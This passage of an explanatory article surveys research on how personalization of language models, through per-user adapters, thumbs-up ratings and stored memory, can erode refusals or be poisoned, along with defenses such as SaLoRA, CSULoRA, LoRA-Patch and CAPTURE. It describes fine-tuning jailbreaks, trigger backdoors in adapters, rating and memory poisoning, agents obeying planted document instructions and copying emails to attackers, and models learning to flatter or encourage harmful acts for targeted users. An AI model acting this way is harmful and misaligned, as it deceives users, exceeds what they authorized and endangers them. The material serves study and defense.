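Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W₀. A reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to eight, and B turns those eight into a change in the layer's output. B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins.

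The training data consists of inputs xᵢ and desired outputs yᵢ. Training adjusts A and B to make this sum smaller:

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

P is the probability that the adapted model assigns to the desired output. If the data contains no examples of harmful requests being refused, no term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

### One adapter per user, and cheaper variants

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a separate adapter for each user. They first trained Llama-2-7B on the task with other people's data, then froze it and trained each adapter on one test user's history. The test users were the 100 with the longest histories for each task. On a movie-tagging task, accuracy rose from 47.8% without personalization to 60.0% with the adapters.

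The desired outputs in these histories were things the users had written or chosen, such as headlines, ratings and tweets. If a service trained adapters this way, a hostile user would write the desired outputs directly. If it trained on chats instead, the desired outputs would be the assistant's replies, and a well-trained model mostly refuses harmful requests. The user would then have to wear down the safeguards with harmless exchanges.

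Giving each user a separate adapter takes a lot of computation and storage when there are many users. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that, for one task, each user's adapter took about 20 minutes to train and 17 MB to store. The paper's alternative trains full adapters only for a group of volunteers, called sharers, and splits each adapter into pieces, one for each place where it changes the model. The system compares a new user's history with the pieces and adds together the best matches, weighted by how well they fit. This needed 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation than separate adapters.

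In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed per-user training. They trained a second network, shared by all users, that converts a numerical summary of a user's written profile and past interactions into all the numbers in A and B in one step. Generating an adapter this way was 33 times faster than training one for each user.

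In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) fitted only eight numbers to each user, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapter they tested. The user's history selects some shared components, the current question adjusts their mixture, and the eight numbers control a further correction.

These experiments measured how well each design served its users. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how the designs work.

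| Design | Fitted or chosen for each user | What a hostile user could influence | Whether others are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapter | Every number in the adapter | The whole adapter, through its training data | No, if the adapter stays with one account |
| Shared pieces | A selection of pieces and their weights | The selection, or the pieces themselves if the user is a sharer | Yes, anyone whose adapter includes a hostile sharer's pieces |
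| Adapter generated from a profile | An adapter that the shared network produces | The profile | Not through the profile, but possibly if the network trains on the hostile user's data |
| Short code | Eight numbers and a selection of shared components | The code and the selection | Not through the code, but possibly if the shared components train on the hostile user's data |

The shared-pieces design gives a harmful adapter piece the clearest route from one user to another. By default, it groups similar volunteers and picks the most active one in each group, even though activity doesn't show that a volunteer is honest. Splitting adapters into pieces is meant to protect the sharer's privacy, but it doesn't protect the recipient from a harmful piece.

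A short code gives a hostile user fewer numbers to manipulate, but eight could still be enough if one of the shared corrections happened to weaken refusals. Generating the adapter from a profile makes false biographies a problem again, because someone who can edit the profile can change the adapter without any training.

### Why ordinary training can weaken refusals

Training on a user's data may weaken safeguards because it improves the model's performance on that data while behavior learned earlier, including refusals, can fade if nothing reinforces it. Another explanation is that refusals and ordinary answers depend on some of the same weights, so training that changes the answers can also change the refusals.

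*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of this overlap in Llama-2-chat-7B. The team trained probes to distinguish the model's internal states for harmful requests and their refusals from those for harmless exchanges. After LoRA training on harmless data, the probes' accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. A probe trained on the old states could fail after any large change to them, so this alone doesn't show that the model had become less able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But when the team trained an adapter designed to preserve those states, probe accuracy stayed near its original level and the model kept refusing harmful requests.

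Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that if harmless requests activate the weights that matter for refusals, the training step for an adapter has a component that overlaps with those weights, so some disturbance is unavoidable unless something blocks it. The argument doesn't establish whether this will make the model refuse less or more.

A third explanation is that training examples that correct needless refusals may also make the model less likely to refuse in general. Suppose a model refuses a locksmith's harmless question about a jammed lock, and the service later trains it on that question paired with a helpful answer. The training corrects the mistake, but the model may also learn a general habit of answering instead of refusing, which could make it more willing to answer a burglar's questions.

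### From harmful examples to harmless ones

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers, changing all of Llama's weights. Their training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harm score.

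| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks on training data at the time did not stop it. Another set of ten examples taught models to put obedience first but contained nothing harmful, and none of the moderation tools tested flagged it. Training on this second set raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama-2.

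Both models are long out of date, and Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publication. But the Alpaca and Dolly results suggested that a customer could weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that screening the data for harmful content would not prevent it.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, showed that some harmless training examples weaken a model's safeguards far more than others. They picked 100 statistically unusual examples from Alpaca and 100 from Dolly, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set. The model's average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.18 to 3.47 with the Alpaca examples and 3.71 with the Dolly ones. Random sets of 100 gave 1.13 and 1.21, while openly harmful examples gave 3.55. Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened models from other companies and, through LoRA adapters, the larger Llama-2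 13B and 70B. Much of the effect survived further training on 2,000 ordinary examples.

This deliberate attack used examples chosen by calculations on a model's weights. An honest user's history would contain such examples only by chance. A provider would still have trouble spotting them, because two standard moderation tools found little wrong with the selected data.

In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether training a model to overcome some refusals would make it overcome others too. They created harmless requests that a model tended to refuse at first and paired them with ordinary, helpful answers. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples each. On a standard set of harmful requests, average harm scores reached 2.1 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.6 to 4.7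 after training on openly harmful data. A content filter flagged none of the new examples.

A smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-8B varied only how often the model refused the training requests beforehand. The team wrote four versions of 100 requests and kept the answers identical. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its harm scores on separate harmful requests were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The team trained on each version only once, but the steady rise is good evidence that reversing the refusals made the model more harmful. The effect was small, however, when the model could fit the new answers by learning a narrow rule about the examples.

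A higher score here often reflects the lack of a refusal more than expert help. In one test, 94% of answers contained no refusal phrase, yet the average harm score was only 2.47. The model refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before training, so training hadn't broadly changed its behavior.

Newer models may resist some of the older methods. An earlier way of selecting harmless examples produced a score of about 3.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat in Guan and colleagues' tests, but only 1.0 to 1.6 for the three models Wang and colleagues tested. The tests used different harmful requests and training settings, which may explain part of the gap.

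The October result is the most worrying for personalization because a service might naturally learn from complaints about needless refusals. A nurse or a locksmith could honestly make many such complaints. But Wang and colleagues designed their examples to have a strong effect, and nobody knows how often real corrections would resemble them.

### Backdoors that need a trigger

In all these experiments, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests in general. A provider can detect that by sending the finished model a set of harmful requests and counting the refusals. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

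Qi and colleagues built a backdoor, activated by a trigger phrase, into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%. Such an adapter could pass a provider's safety test and still give harmful answers to someone who knew the phrase. In a system where users share pieces of their adapters, a hostile user might pass part of a backdoor to strangers, although combining it with other people's pieces could also break it.

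*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) compares two ways to find backdoors. The attacker in the study publishes an adapter for other people to download. The adapter turns a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a classifier that labels text as an attack or as harmless. After training on 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, the classifier labeled every attack containing the trigger as harmless, while its accuracy on normal text stayed around 95%.

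The behavioral test adds many phrases to the input and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's answers. It may work without the exact trigger because the backdoor also responded to other phrases with the same distinctive word. Weight inspection measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies across the model's parts, without running the model.

Lelle scored both methods by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On the small Qwen model, weight inspection scored 1. The behavioral test also scored 1 when its phrases overlapped with the trigger, and about 0.92 when they didn't. Without that overlap, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters at a setting with no false alarms.

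On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the same weight measure fell to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the poison did. The behavioral test still worked without new settings. On a small Llama model, the original weight measure did little better than guessing, but other weight measures correctly separated all six adapters into clean and backdoored. A defender would therefore need adapters known to be clean or backdoored for each base model to find out which measure works.

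The behavioral test also has limits. When a different trigger made of common words was used, no other kind of phrase in the test set activated the backdoor, and one of the detector's two measures failed completely. A chat assistant would also be harder to test than this classifier, which had only two possible answers.

A smaller adapter was also harder to backdoor. With the same 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked in every attack at ranks 16 and 32 but in only 52.8% at rank 8, with almost no difference in normal accuracy. This somewhat supports keeping the personal part of a model small, although the larger Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples.

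### Defenses during training, after training and in use

SaLoRA limits what an adapter can change while it trains. Li and colleagues first ran roughly 300 harmful requests and their refusals through the original model and found the main directions in the resulting internal states. They collected these directions in a matrix U and filtered the adapter's output through

C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves an output unchanged, and UUᵀ picks out the part of an output that lies along the protected directions. Subtracting UUᵀ from I gives a matrix that removes that part, so training can change the output only in other directions.

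After training on Alpaca, three Llama models with ordinary adapters gave harmful answers to between 8.7% and 31.7% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% to 4.4% with SaLoRA. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests before training. Training raised this to as much as 82.5% with an ordinary adapter but lowered it to between 31.7% and 36.5% with SaLoRA. The test requests came from the same collection as those used to find the directions SaLoRA protects, which probably made the test easier for SaLoRA.

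Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, correct an adapter after it has finished training. They subtract the weights of the model before its instruction and safety training from those of the released model, and treat the main directions of the difference as related to safety. They then split the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether its input side and output side lie along those directions. The part that does so on both sides stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks to

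1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

of its original size. E measures how large that part is, and E_ref is a reference value based mainly on the part that stays. If E is three times E_ref, for example, the method keeps a quarter of that part.

The team mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones. Ordinary adapters trained on this mixture raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 60.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% for Gemma-3-4B. Correction lowered the rates to 1.7% and 1.4%. The Llama model lost 3.8 points on an instruction-following test but still did better than before personalization, and the Gemma model gained 1.4 points.

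SaLoRA did much worse in the same experiment. Its attack success rate was 40.6% for Llama and 54.6% for Gemma, and the Gemma rate was higher than with an ordinary adapter. Protecting a model from accidental damage by harmless data may be quite different from protecting it against unsafe examples. But the CSULoRA team gave SaLoRA only 64 safety examples, far fewer than its designers used, so the comparison may understate how well SaLoRA can protect a model.

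The CSULoRA team counted any answer without a recognized refusal phrase as a successful attack and did not judge its content. The method also checks which directions a change lies along but not whether it pushes toward or away from safety, so a change that reversed some of the safety training could in principle pass through untouched. The unsafe examples in the test were not designed to exploit this, so the low attack success rates may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

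*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's internal state as it generates text, without changing the adapter. At each of several late layers, the method subtracts the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. It calculates this direction with and without the adapter, and uses both results to push the state back toward refusal. Lu and colleagues' activation capping also adjusts internal states during use, but only when they pass a set limit.

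Huo and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor on two Llama models and one Mistral model, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Without a defense, the triggers worked 74–78% of the time on average. Steering reduced this to 39–50%, while three older defenses left it above 70%.

| Defense | When it acts | Training data in the main test | Harmful answers, ordinary adapter and with defense | Main costs |
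|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | During training | Harmless | 8.7–31.7% → 1.4–4.4% on three Llama models | About 7 extra minutes before a 3-hour training run, and twice the adapter storage |
| CSULoRA | After training | 5% unsafe | 60.6% → 1.7% and 48.9% → 1.4% | Requires the model's weights from before safety training, and some loss of usefulness on one model |
| LoRA-Patch | During use | 5% poisoned with a backdoor | 74–78% → 39–50% when the trigger is present | About 15 seconds to prepare, and 1.4 to 2.3 points of accuracy on mathematics problems |

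Readers can't use the table to rank the defenses, because each row involves a different threat and a different way of counting harmful answers. A provider could also combine the defenses, since they act at different stages.

Mixing refusals into the training data is a simpler option. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they trained it on the Alpaca dataset instead, even 1,000 safe examples reduced the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the rate before training. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safe examples lowered the harm caused by their unusual training examples. A provider that runs the training can add safe examples to every user's data, but this doesn't fully restore the original safeguards.

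### What a user could do to their own hosted adapter

The claim that users could poison their own hosted adapters through ordinary use is inferred from fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers chose the training data, and from studies of how well personal and shared adapters work. The closest example is the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the provider ran the training and the customer never held the weights. But the customer uploaded a dataset containing both the requests and the desired answers, whereas someone using a chat assistant would normally write only the requests.

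The attack would work through ordinary use only if the service trained on enough material that the user controls, and if its filters, training method and any tests of the finished adapter failed to prevent or catch the weakening of refusals. The experiments show that data can pass a content filter and still weaken refusals. They don't show whether months of chat would contain enough of the right material, especially if a service mixes examples of refusals into the training data or trains only a few parameters per user. The newer experiments used open models, most of them small, so their rates may not apply to a large commercial assistant.

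Testing adapters trained on honest users' data would be a sensible start. If a few months of normal personalization already made a model answer harmful requests more often, a hostile user would have less work to do. Researchers could separate the adapter's effect from that of memory by sending the same harmful requests with the adapter on and off, with no user profile in the input.

The defenses described here do little to stop someone who has the model's weights. That person can leave them out and train directly on harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2. Backdoor checks can still protect people who download an adapter from a stranger.

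## Ratings from one user that change the model for everyone

When someone presses thumbs-up in a chat app, the provider may use that rating to train the next version of the shared model. The rating can then change the model for every user, whereas a private adapter affects only the account whose data trained it. Nothing in the other users' profiles would explain the change.

### How a reaction becomes training data

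*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on users' reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users could attach a heart to any reply, and about 0.1% of messages received one. Meta collected a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and used them to train a reward model, which predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. The chat model then wrote several replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts.

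Replies with hearts made up 0.1% of messages but 10% of the training data. This gives people who rate often a lot of influence.

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering out these examples with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team kept them, along with adversarial examples, and relied on the safety reward to offset their effect. In a live test, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score fell somewhat. It also said goodbye too often, apparently because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat.

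Other methods train directly on the ratings, without a reward model. One of them, KTO, minimizes the average of

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

Here f is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and r is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training. z measures how much training has changed the model overall, β sets how strongly the loss reacts, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. No term in the formula depends on whether the answer was true or safe, or on who rated it.

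### The MIT experiment

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hostile user who can rate a chat model's answers, but not write them, can still teach the model to give an answer the user chooses. The user phrases requests so that the model sometimes gives the wanted answer and sometimes the ordinary one, then approves the first and disapproves the second. After training on these ratings, the model favors the approved answer even when other people ask about the subject normally.

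The MIT team tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated the hostile user's ratings and used a public dataset for everyone else's. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile.

| What the hostile ratings favored | Chosen in two-option questions | Given in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that an invented animal exists | 5% before, 65% after | Little or no effect |
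| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The model mostly did not repeat the false claims in open answers, even when as many as 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a provider that checked only overall ability would miss the change.

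The result also depends on the training method. Under a second method, DPO, Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers. These look much weaker than the figures under KTO, although they describe the effects as comparable.

The setup only partly resembles a real training pipeline. Companies do train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one person could plausibly submit 200 of them. In the team's tests, the requests produced the intended answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen and 68% with Zephyr. But the team wrote the logs themselves instead of attacking a live service, and their training had no safety reward like Meta's and no filter on the ratings.

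The study did not test refusals. Its closest result involves insecure code, a harmful behavior that ratings made more common. A user can only reward what the model produces, so ratings would probably have the most effect on borderline requests that the model sometimes answers. If the model always refuses, the user first has to jailbreak it, or get past its safeguards, and then approve the result.

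### Praise for jailbroken answers

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two public collections of real users' chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for praise or complaints in the message after each reply. In one conversation, the user praised the model for a jailbroken answer.

Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreak attempts in which the user praised the model to encourage it to do harmful tasks. Such praise could push the model further in the current chat, as in an escalation attack. If the provider trains the model on praise, it could also reinforce the harmful answer.

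The analysis doesn't show how common this is. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise, and it correctly distinguished praise, complaints and other messages only 55% of the time on conversations they had labeled by hand. LMSYS also comes from a site where people test models, so it probably contains more jailbreak attempts than ordinary use would. When the researchers trained two small models to repeat praised answers and avoid criticized ones, the models' answers improved on some tests and got worse on others. The researchers didn't measure whether the models became more harmful.

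Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) measured harm using simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up ratings from therapy-like chats. The simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them.

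When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and give harmful answers only to them. The other 98% did not cancel the effect, because the model could satisfy both groups. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. The users who rewarded harmful answers were gullible, but Williams and colleagues point out that a hostile user could use ratings to train a model to behave harmfully only toward people who share that user's profile.

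### A task done well and a task permitted

Approval can also teach the wrong lesson when the user means well and the answer was good. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on the agent platform OpenClaw. A simulated, honest user asked the agent to read a document and carry out the task it described, then thanked the agent when it succeeded. Later, the user asked only for a report on a new document that contained a similar task written by an outsider. The researchers counted how often the agent carried out the outsider's task anyway.

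The agent learned in one of two ways. Either the feedback adjusted its model's weights, or another model turned past sessions into written skills, which the system added to the agent's instructions. Across five tasks, weight updates raised the average rate of unauthorized actions by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and written skills raised it by 14.0 to 48.8 points. The largest increase came from written skills in GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after twelve conversations per task.

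Wang and colleagues call the cause "authorization conflation". The user's thanks showed that the agent had done the task well. But the task was permitted only because the user had asked for it, and no conversation showed the agent what to do when the user hadn't asked, so it could learn the simpler rule of carrying out any instructions in a document. One of the written skills contained almost exactly this rule, with no mention of checking what the user wanted.

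To test this explanation, the team varied the feedback given to Qwen3.8-27B on one task:

| Conversations the agent learned from | Unauthorized actions afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Thanks for carrying out a task the user had authorized | 35.8% |
| The same, plus thanks for reading documents that contained no task | 35.0% |
| The same, plus thanks for reading documents and leaving their tasks alone | 5.8% |

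More positive feedback made a difference only when it covered cases in which the agent should hold back. In another test, marking the documents as outside material, a standard defense, cut the rate from 95.0% to 37.5% when the agent learned through its weights and from 97.5% to 47.5% when it learned through written skills.

The experiment used a short run of similar conversations rather than months of varied use, and the changes affected only one user's agent. It also tested whether the agent would obey an outsider, not whether it would refuse its own user's harmful requests. But a shared model that learns from approval could make the same kind of mistake. If a nurse approves a detailed answer about drug doses, her rating records that the answer was useful to her, but the model could learn to give the same detail to anyone who asks.

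### The GPT-4o update of spring 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account in May. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

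This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from ratings. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it could easily have had the same bias. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

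This happened without anyone attacking the system. OpenAI said the model fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, but did not report that it had become more willing to help with crimes. The episode shows that ratings can help shift a shared model when many people favor the same behavior, but not whether one person's ratings can do so.

### Whether pooling dilutes one person's influence

Hillel and colleagues argue that an attack's success depends more on the number of hostile ratings than on their share of the total, so other users' ratings may not drown out one person's, as is often assumed. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, their model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any hostile ratings. Ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they may do little to counter the hostile ones.

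However, hostile ratings made up about 1% of the data in that test. In a collection the size of Meta's, 100 ratings would be 0.01%, and nobody has tested the attack at that level. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading this kind of training may require many poisoned preferences. Refusals may also be harder to shift than an obscure claim, because safety training includes many examples that favor refusing.

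Filtering offers limited protection. In Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the data and looked so much like ordinary ones that detecting them was ineffective. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the effect. The attacker in that study also wrote the answers being rated, which a chat user can't do. A provider could instead look for a training method that gives raters no reason to lie, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, with k raters, any such method can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the benefit that the best model would give them.

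If a provider trains on a random tenth of all ratings, a user's 100 hostile ratings are cut to about 10, but they make up about the same share of the training data. Sampling therefore helps mainly when the harm depends on the number of hostile ratings rather than their share.

No study has measured how many coordinated accounts an attacker would need. The closest evidence comes from public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated in simulations that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's rank on a site with no defenses. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found that fewer than 2,000 votes out of 100,000 could move many models up two or three places, and that larger moves took more votes. Both studies count votes rather than accounts. Leaderboards also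 differ from model training because they only add up votes, while a model also generalizes from its training data.

It is still unclear how many accounts an attacker would need. As a rough example, suppose a provider trains on a million ratings and counts at most ten from each account. If 100 hostile ratings are enough whatever the total, an attacker needs 10 accounts. If the attack needs 1% of the data, it takes 10,000 ratings and 1,000 accounts. Login requirements, rate limits and bot detection, all recommended in the 2025 leaderboard study, would make the attack harder in either case.

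## Auditing what an assistant has learned about a user

Nobody can read a shared model's weights to find out whose ratings changed them, but most profiles consist of text, so a person or a program can check them entry by entry. A profile audit is a check on what a system has learned about a user, where each entry came from and how it affects answers. An auditor has four questions about each entry:

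- Who wrote it?
- Does it reflect a real change in what the user wants?
- Should the system store it?
- Does it change the assistant's answers?

An entry can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to remember that he turns off certificate checks while debugging. He wrote the entry and it describes what he wants, but if the assistant later applies it to a payment system, the code will be insecure. If a burglar tells the assistant that he is a locksmith, that entry also comes from the account holder, but it is false.

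### Entries that an outsider planted

In most studies of memory poisoning, an outsider puts text in a document or web page that an honest user's assistant then reads. The text would normally affect only the chat in which the assistant reads it. Once saved to the user's profile, it can return in later chats, where the model treats it as trusted information. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the effect lasts as long as the memory does.

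Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, report that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. There is typically no check between a model's decision to save something and the saving itself. They describe four ways in which an AI agent comes to write to its long-term memory:

- It follows an explicit instruction to remember something, which may come from a document instead of the user.
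- It judges, under a general rule from its developer, that something is worth keeping.
- It condenses a long session into a summary.
- It turns a finished task into a procedure for similar tasks.

A filter has an obvious phrase to look for only when the text explicitly tells the model to remember something. Otherwise the model chooses what to keep, and planted text can look like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent platforms, OpenClaw and HERMES, and 50.5% of them succeeded on average. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

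In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured the writing, retrieval and later use of memories separately. They added instructions to ordinary documents and checked whether the assistant stored a false memory about its simulated, honest user. In a separate test, they put false memories directly into the user's profile and started a new conversation without the document. The table covers later tasks on a related subject, with memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files.

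| Model | False memory written | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed far more in what they stored than in how they used it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored these false memories, but it acted on most of those it was shown. It was less cautious about the user's preferences, beliefs and similar matters, storing 64.2% of false memories of this kind. When the later task was on an unrelated subject, the system retrieved the false memory only 13% to 18% of the time. When storage, retrieval and use were run together, the false memory changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

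Strict instructions against saving anything from outside material helped, but not reliably. With the best version, GPT-5.5 stored 1.2% of false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%, and Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2%, down from 95.0%. An attacker who had seen the new instructions and adapted to them raised those rates to 15.2% and 64.6%.

A stored instruction can also go unused, so good behavior on one task doesn't show that a profile is clean. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026, using simulated office tools. A planted document told the agent to copy outgoing emails to an outside address, and in a later session the agent was asked to draft a status email. Eighteen models sent the attacker a copy in at least some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, but they almost never sent any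 email, since the request was only for a draft. When they were then asked to send one, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6.

Leong also removed the tool that lets an agent read its stored entries, which stopped the attack on eight of nine open models. In a further test, however, three models found the planted document again and followed it directly in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Deleting a planted entry may therefore achieve little while the agent can still reach the document it came from.

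### How CAPTURE decides what to store

These studies give good reason to use an origin filter, which accepts what the user typed and rejects what came from documents, web pages or tools. But Dash et al. and Pulipaka et al. both assume an attacker who cannot write as the user. An adversarial user's entries do come from the user, so the filter accepts them. The filter can also fail with honest users, who may paste in a paragraph that someone else wrote or change their minds because of a document they have summarized.

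CAPTURE (Hossain et al., September 2026) tries to judge whether a new claim is authentic from both the claim's origin and the account's whole history. A small language model first reads each message, document or tool result and extracts any claim about the user's preferences. It records the claim's source, how widely it applies, and whether it sounds permanent or temporary. About seven in ten items contain no such claim, so the model must also learn when to extract nothing.

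A second component, called the gate, then chooses among six actions. In the case of the user who liked detailed explanations until a sentence asked for short summaries, the gate can

- keep the old entry and ignore the claim,
- add the claim as a new entry,
- narrow an entry to one setting, such as short summaries for meetings only,
- replace the old entry,
- put the claim in quarantine, or
- ask the user.

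The gate gives each of the six actions a probability p and asks the user when the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, passes a threshold. Entropy is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all six are equally likely. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most one question in every twelve interactions, because constant questions would annoy people.

Entries belong to one of three timescales. Stable entries cover lasting values, contextual entries cover a project or subject, and transient entries cover the goals of a session. Without new support, confidence in an entry fades in proportion to

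e^(−γt)

where t is the number of days since something last confirmed it, and γ is 0.01 for stable entries, 0.1 for contextual ones and 0.5 for transient ones. After nine days of silence, a stable entry keeps about 91% of its weight, a contextual one 41% and a transient one 1%. (A learned factor adjusts these figures.) Replacing a stable entry takes repeated, confident statements from the user, so one sentence can't redefine who they are.

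A quarantined claim stays in storage, but the system can't retrieve it, so it doesn't affect answers. If other evidence supports the claim within about 14 days, it becomes a normal entry. Otherwise the system drops it. Of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked, 58% were dropped this way, so the gate can often work without an immediate judgment on whether a claim is real.

### The least error a rule can make

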